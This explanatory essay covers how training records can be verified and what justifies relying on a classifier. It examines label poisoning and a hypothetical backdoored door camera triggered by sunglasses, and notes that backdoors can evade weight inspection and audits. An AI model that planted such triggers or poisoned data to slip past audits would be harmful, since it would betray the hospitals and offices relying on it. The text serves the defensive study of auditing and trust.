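The verification also depends on the attestation software, which runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma allow for a dishonest developer who controls the training code, data, memory and storage, but they assume this developer cannot forge the attestation software's behaviour, extract its code, or modify it without invalidating the record. The software is deliberately hard to read, but they treat its security as an engineering assumption and do not prove it. A developer who defeated its protections could perhaps sign a clean record for a poisoned model. Stronger cryptography could replace the assumption, but the overheads were measured on the faster version that relies on it.

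### The right data with the wrong labels

These methods are designed to establish which data and procedure produced a model, but none of them shows that the labels were right. If the hospital's record contains the intensive-care scans with every "fluid" recorded as "no fluid", a replay will reproduce the training exactly and a zero-knowledge proof of the run will be valid, even though the model is still just as wrong about the ward.

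Nguyen and colleagues include poisoned labels among the attacks that their system detects, but the verifier had the approved dataset, and the system would not have detected poisoned labels that were already in it. They tested the system on small networks, combining random replay with a statistical comparison to an honest run, which took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of retraining once. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the developer has honestly committed to.

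The same limit applies whenever a computer certifies where information came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A certificate can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

A verified training record still helps someone looking for wrong labels, because it ensures that the labels they examine are the ones the model learned from. If the record includes an early checkpoint, it also makes the search easier. A supplier who has committed to a training set containing poisoned data can no longer remove that data before an audit, although the auditor still has to recognise it.

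To support a claim that the labels are correct, the record would also need to cover how people or software produced them:

- **Who labelled each example.** An auditor who knows that one program read all the reports from the ward can look for a mistake that it made throughout. If several people labelled an example, the record should keep each person's answer as well as the final label.
- **The instructions they followed.** Without them, an auditor has to write new criteria first, as Larson and Leach did for RVL-CDIP. They also show whether the labels measure what the user cares about, such as a patient's health rather than the cost of care.
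- **How often the labellers agreed.** Frequent disagreement suggests careless work or unclear cases. Agreement is weaker evidence, because labellers can share a mistake.
- **A comparison with a trusted sample.** Experts relabel some examples, preferably with better information, such as a later CT scan. If they check 300 random labels and find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

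As in a replay, the developer should commit to the labels before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise the developer could correct only the labels it expects the experts to see. The 1% limit applies only to the dataset as a whole, so the auditor should draw a separate sample from each ward. Even then, a few hundred checks would probably miss a small number of poisoned examples.

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this information. Providers of high-risk systems must document where their training data came from and how they selected, cleaned and labelled the data. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus postpones them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models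 have had to publish a summary of their training content, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Nobody can replay the training from a summary, and the Act does not require proof that the documented data were the data used. A few developers voluntarily publish much more. The research group EleutherAI has released the checkpoints of its Pythia language models together with the exact order of their training data, and Choi and colleagues were therefore able to try out their memorisation test on these models.

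## Philosophical arguments about what justifies reliance on a classifier

A verified training record shows which labels a classifier learned from, and a test shows how often its answers match other labels. A doctor who reads "no fluid, 97%" still has to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers have long argued about what justifies a belief, and several have recently applied their theories to machine learning.

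Three cases show where these theories differ. In the noise case, a hospital trained its chest X-ray classifier on labels that were wrong at random 10% of the time, and the classifier is right on 95% of a correctly labeled test set. In the ward case, the training and test labels both record "no fluid" for the intensive-care ward's scans that show fluid. In the camera case, an attacker has planted a backdoor in the office door camera, but the person at the door is the manager and isn't wearing the attacker's sunglasses.

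### Reliable processes

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Goldman observed in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation tend to produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. The process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also doesn't have to know why the process works.

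This makes the theory attractive for opaque models. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people who rely on such models implicitly accept reliabilism. They compare a bird-recognition model to an expert birdwatcher, who identifies a species at a glance but can't explain how. (Goldman counted only processes inside the believer's nervous system, so applying the theory to a model extends it.)

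In the noise case, a reliabilist can easily justify believing the classifier's answers, because 95% of them are right. But a classifier can give reliable answers with unreliable confidence percentages. Khan and Misri's noisiest model, for example, was right much more often than its average confidence suggested, so a reliabilist could count a belief in its answers as justified but not a belief in its percentages.

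In Goldman's theory, whether a belief is justified also depends on where it came from. Even good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so Goldman requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually yields truths when its inputs are true. The inputs must themselves be justified. Training resembles reasoning from labels, and a label from someone who is right 90% of the time is plausibly justified even when it is wrong. It is harder to call labels justified when they come from software that misread one ward's template every time.

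Even if the developer trained the ward classifier flawlessly on those labels, only the last stage of its history was sound. Goldman calls the weaker standard that requires only this "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism" and argues that it isn't enough for knowledge. A cryptographic proof of training would show only that the last stage was sound.

*The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) discusses the well-known objection that someone whose beliefs came from reliable clairvoyance would still seem unjustified in holding them. A doctor who trusts an untested classifier that happens to be excellent is in much the same position. Goldman's paper gives the partial reply that a belief also loses its justification if the believer could and should have used another available process that would have led them to give it up. This reply covers a doctor who ignores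 a warning, but it does not clearly cover one who has no evidence either way.

### Reliable over which inputs?

Whether the ward classifier is reliable depends on how one describes the process that produces its outputs. Suppose it outputs "no fluid, 97%" for 1,000 scans. Fifty of them come from the ward, where it always gives this output, and 30 of those 50 show fluid. The output is correct for 931 of the other 950. It is therefore correct for about 95% of all the scans, but for only 40% of those from the ward.

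| Process | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| "No fluid, 97%" on any scan | 1,000 | 95.1% |
| The same answer on a scan from the ward | 50 | 40% |
| The same answer on a ward scan that shows fluid | 30 | 0% |
| The same answer on one particular scan | 1 | 0% or 100% |

All four descriptions can fit the same answer to the same patient. This is the generality problem, which Goldman raised in the original paper. A process described narrowly enough happens only once, so it is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Goldman thought people ordinarily describe processes broadly, but he had no precise rule for how broadly.

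A doctor can't use the third description without already knowing whether there is fluid. The second seems the most useful, since the doctor knows which ward the scan came from. But no test in this hospital would reveal the 40%, because the test labels contain the same error.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe a proposal by Stefan Buijsman that favours descriptions like the second. It requires a classifier to be reliable only in a range of circumstances similar to the actual one, but the range must be wide enough that the link between input and output isn't accidental. The problem then becomes how to choose a similarity measure. For example, a measure based on the patient's age and sex would group the ward's scans with everyone else's.

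In the camera case, the circumstances most similar to the manager's arrival are other people arriving without the sunglasses, and the camera is reliable in those circumstances. Goldman also considered judging a process only by its success in environments nobody has manipulated, which would give the same verdict. But an office installs a door camera partly because somebody may try to fool it.

Statisticians have their own answer to the question of which inputs count. They measure reliability over the distribution that produced the test examples. For a fixed model and $N$ fresh random examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

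$$P\bigl(|\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 test examples, the chance that a classifier's test accuracy differs from its accuracy on the whole distribution by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Grote and colleagues stress that the developer must not have used the test examples to choose the model, and that later inputs must come from the same distribution. Good accuracy on the training data alone is very weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new inputs, because a deep network can fit pure noise.

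An attacker in sunglasses violates the condition about later inputs, so the guarantee covers the manager but not the attacker. In the ward case, both conditions can hold. The same ward sends the same kind of scan after deployment, and "true accuracy" in the formula means agreement with labels recorded in the same way. The guarantee is therefore correct about agreement with those labels, but it doesn't establish how often the classifier is right.

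One might object that no instrument could be reliable under every change of conditions. Grote and colleagues describe a more modest standard, on which a model is robust if its performance stays acceptable, given how serious errors would be, under the changes one can reasonably expect. Someone still has to foresee those changes, and Grote and colleagues conclude that clean guarantees are not yet available.

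### Looking inside the model, or at how people made it

Some philosophers and computer scientists think a user needs to see how the model reached its answer. On this transparency view, as Juan Durán's *Beyond transparency* describes it, a user is justified in relying on an output if someone has shown how the algorithm produced it and the user has reason to believe that account. One tool for explaining outputs, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near a single input. It might show that a diagnosis of flu depended on sneezing and headache.

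In the ward case, such a tool could reveal more than an accuracy test. If it showed that "no fluid" depended on the typical look of a bedside scan rather than on the lungs, a radiologist would be suspicious. In the camera case, it would probably show that the camera had used the manager's face. That explanation would be correct but would give no hint of the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some networks, no efficient inspection of the weights would give any hint of a backdoor either.

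Durán objects that explaining how a model works doesn't justify believing its output. The main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photos to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals". It had an AUC of 0.954, and when they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%. They took this drop as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán argues that showing which facial features produced the answer would only describe the network's procedure and could not justify believing, on the basis of someone's face, that they are a criminal.

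The ward classifier would pass Wu and Zhang's check too, because the ward's errors, unlike random labels, follow a pattern. Defenders of transparency could reply, as Durán acknowledges, that experts can compare the features a model uses with what they know about the subject. But Grote and colleagues point out that explanation tools can give conflicting explanations, can be plainly wrong and are vulnerable to attack, so a user also needs a reason to trust the tool.

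Durán's alternative, computational reliabilism, keeps the requirement that the algorithm be right most of the time but looks for evidence of this outside its inner workings. There are three kinds of reliability indicator:

- technical performance, which includes accuracy, error handling and the way people collected and curated the data
- scientific practice, such as the use of expert knowledge and established theory
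- social assessment, through debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant community

On this view, accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. The noise classifier would probably do well. The ward classifier has excellent measured accuracy, but a careful review of the labels or a debate with radiologists might show that it is unreliable. Durán describes a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but physicians considered the model unreliable because they expected it to assume the same care for every patient.

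Whether the camera is reliable depends largely on what "most of the time" means. Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, treats reliability as a frequency, so a backdoor that nobody has used yet would not count against the camera. *Beyond transparency* treats reliability as a propensity, which includes what the algorithm would do in an appropriate range of cases that may never occur. Whether that range should include an attacker wearing the sunglasses that trigger the backdoor is another instance of the generality problem.

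Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism relies on experts and on a field's established standards, which new models often disrupt. The theory may therefore presuppose the understanding it is supposed to provide. Durán answers that all such justification is provisional and that science corrects itself in the same way. Durán also admits having no general rule for weighing conflicting indicators. This gap matters in the ward case, where a single radiologist's doubts might have to outweigh 95% accuracy.

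### Right answers for the wrong reason

Suppose the ward classifier outputs "no fluid" for a ward patient who has none. The answer is true, and the process that produced it counts as reliable if described in the broadest terms. But the classifier would have given the same answer if the patient's chest had been full of fluid.

Jonathan Vandenburgh argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that trust requires knowledge, not just reliability. A person who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true and justified belief but doesn't know the time. One explanation is the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if their belief is true in every nearby possible situation where they would still hold it. If the person had looked a minute later, they would still have believed it was 8:14 and been wrong, so the belief is unsafe.

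By this test, nobody can know from the ward classifier that a ward patient has no fluid, even when its answer is right. In the noise case, an answer about a clear scan can be safe, because the classifier has learned to tell fluid from no fluid and would also be right about a slightly different scan. An answer about a borderline scan may be unsafe, although the classifier's overall accuracy is the same.

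Vandenburgh thinks that vulnerability to attack undermines knowledge only when an attack is likely enough. A visitor to a zoo can know that an animal is a zebra, even though someone could have painted a mule to look like one. But in a district full of fake barn fronts, a driver who happens to look at a real barn doesn't know that it is one. So whether a guard knows that the manager is at the door depends partly on how often attackers turn up in those sunglasses. The guard can't observe how often that happens, and an attack is more likely when someone has planted a backdoor than when the weakness is accidental.

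A reliabilist could object that odd reasons matter only if they cause errors. Vandenburgh replies with a legal example. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, blaming it for every accident involving an unidentified bus would usually be right, but no court should hold it liable on that statistic alone. The reply is stronger for punishment than for medicine, where doctors often have to act on probabilities.

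It is also unclear how to measure which situations are nearby. Vandenburgh notes that moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the situation. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's scan with a sick patient's, the pixels would match the sick patient's scan exactly, but the situation would be very different.

### Support from the training examples

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2019), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, turn justification into something a program can calculate for each prediction. For a new input $x$, their method finds the training examples close to $x$ in one or more layers of the network and collects their recorded labels. If any layer has no close examples, the set of justified classes $J(x)$ is empty. Otherwise it contains every label found in any of the layers. With $g(x)$ as the network's answer, the verdict is:

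- "I know" if $J(x)$ contains $g(x)$ and nothing else
- "I may know" if it contains $g(x)$ and other classes
- "I don't know" if it doesn't contain $g(x)$

On handwritten digits, the version that uses neighbours within a fixed distance labelled 59% of ordinary test images "I know", and the network was right on 99.7% of these. The researchers then altered the images to fool the network. A rule that accepted answers above a confidence threshold still accepted the network's answers on 85% of the altered images, and fewer than 3% of those answers were right. The neighbour method accepted practically none.

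The method does much worse with corrupted labels. In the noise case, if a clear scan has ten close neighbours, the chance that all ten have the correct label is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The method would therefore return "I may know" for most clear scans, even though the classifier is right. In the ward case, a scan's closest neighbours are likely to be other scans from the ward, all labelled "no fluid", so the method returns "I know", which may be false. It would also return "I know" for the manager's face, correctly, because the neighbours are ordinary pictures of the manager.

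Virani and colleagues could reply that they deliberately drop truth from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because nobody can consult the truth in practice. They aim for an answer only as strong as the evidence permits. This approach is reasonable for unfamiliar inputs, but it treats the labels as evidence that needs no support, which Goldman's theory doesn't allow.

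### When the answer affects someone's life

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing an opaque model, but deny that it can justify every use of one. For example, a risk score may help keep a prisoner in jail, and the prisoner can't present extenuating circumstances to the model. A high rate of reoffending in a group of 10,000 doesn't explain why this individual would reoffend.

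Smart and colleagues argue that using a classifier to make decisions about people also needs a moral justification. The person affected must be able to contest the decision, and identifiable people must answer for it. Since the model can't meet either requirement, they propose a "wrapper" of human procedures around it.

One objection is that human judgement, like the birdwatcher's, is opaque too. Smart and colleagues could reply that people, unlike a model, can hear new information and bear responsibility. By their standard, even the noise classifier's 95% accuracy would not entitle a hospital to refuse treatment without offering a way to appeal.

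An appeals procedure could also expose errors that tests miss, but only if somebody complains. A ward patient told "no fluid" may have no reason to doubt the result, and a stranger whom the camera mistakes for the manager and lets in will not appeal.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Account | Noise case | True "no fluid" answer in the ward case | Camera case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | Justified | Depends on how broadly one describes the process | Justified on ordinary inputs |
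| Transparency | Justified if the features make medical sense | Doubtful if the bedside setting drove the answer | Nothing looks wrong |
| Computational reliabilism | Probably justified | Depends on who checked the labels | Depends on whether attacks count |
| Knowledge | Known if the scan is clear | Not known | Known if attacks are unlikely |
| Training support | Often "I may know" | "I know" | "I know" |

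The sharpest disagreement is about the ward. Virani and colleagues' method gives its most favorable result there because it measures agreement among labels, and these labels agree perfectly. Vandenburgh's condition gives the least favorable result because it depends on what the classifier would have output if the patient had been ill. The two accounts agree on the facts about the classifier but differ on whether support has to connect an answer to the patient or only to the data.

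### Learning that the labels were corrupted

Suppose the doctor has accepted "no fluid" when an email arrives saying that many of the training labels were wrong. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two ways new information can defeat a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a CT scan that shows fluid. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. The email is an undercutting defeater because it gives the doctor a reason to doubt the classifier's output without showing that the patient has fluid.

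Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* gives an example very close to corrupted labels. A pollster asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote, and 87% say Republican. The pollster then learns that the respondents chose their answers by tossing coins. Texas might still vote 87% Republican, but the poll is no longer a reason to think so.

In the ward case, the discovery about the labels completely undercuts the classifier's output as evidence about the ward's patients. The classifier outputs "no fluid" whether or not there is fluid, so the probability of fluid returns to what it was before the output, which is 60% in the invented example. The doctor now has good reason to expect fluid because fluid is common in that ward, not because of the discovery about the labels.

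Philosophers disagree about why an undercutting defeater works. On a standard account close to Pollock's, it is a reason to deny that the evidence exists because the conclusion is true. Sturgeon objects that this doesn't explain the loss of support, since one can consistently believe both that the poll answers came from coin tosses and that 87% will vote Republican. Both sides agree that the pollster should stop relying on the poll.

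The email has much less effect in the noise case. Under Pollock's rule, a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. The email defeats the argument that the classifier is right because it learned from good labels, but the argument from the clean test doesn't depend on the training labels. In the ward case, the same discovery defeats both arguments because the test labels also contain the error.

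### What could restore the support

An undercutting defeater can itself be defeated, and Pollock holds that this restores the original argument. A verified training record could show that the developer never used the batch of labels described in the email, and the doctor would again have reason to believe the classifier's output. The record would instead confirm the problem if the developer did use the batch.

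Otherwise, justification requires new evidence. Radiologists could relabel a sample of the ward's scans and test the classifier on them, but given the figures above, this would confirm that it fails there. Correcting the labels and retraining would produce a different classifier, which would need its own test and would not justify relying on answers the old one has already given. A radiologist who looks at one of those old scans can justify a belief about that patient, but the justification then comes from the radiologist. Grote and colleagues also discuss randomised trials of whether a model helps clinicians make more reliable decisions. If such a trial tracked patient outcomes, it could reveal errors that a comparison with the recorded labels would miss.

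A suspected backdoor is harder to address, because more tests on ordinary faces would only support the claim that the camera works on ordinary faces, which nobody doubted. The office could retrain the camera on data it trusts. Vandenburgh mentions that controlling access to a system can also protect it, so a guard could ask visitors to take off glasses and jewellery. That would restore much of the support for relying on the camera even if nobody found the trigger, at least if the trigger is something a visitor can take off.

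### A well-founded answer and an entitled user

An answer can be well founded even when a person isn't entitled to rely on it. Goldman imagines a man whose parents tell him a false but convincing story that his memories of being seven are the product of amnesia. His memories are accurate, but once he has heard the story, he isn't justified in trusting them. Similarly, a credible but false report of sabotage doesn't change the noise classifier's accuracy, but a doctor who has read the report can't simply ignore it.

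The reverse happens in the ward case. A doctor who has seen a good test report and no warning has done as well as anyone could expect, but the answer is poorly founded. Goldman reserves the stronger sense of "justified" for beliefs whose whole history is sound, though he admits that it is tempting to call such a doctor justified relative to what they already believed.

The hospital may be less entitled to rely on the classifier than its doctor is. Goldman's condition about other available processes covers recalling and assessing evidence one already has, but not necessarily gathering more. A hospital that had an audit of the ward's labels on file but never read it would fail this condition, while one that never commissioned an audit might pass. That seems too lenient toward an institution that chooses which classifier its doctors use. Under computational reliabilism, the missing audit would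 count against the classifier, and Smart and colleagues would want someone at the hospital to be held accountable for it.
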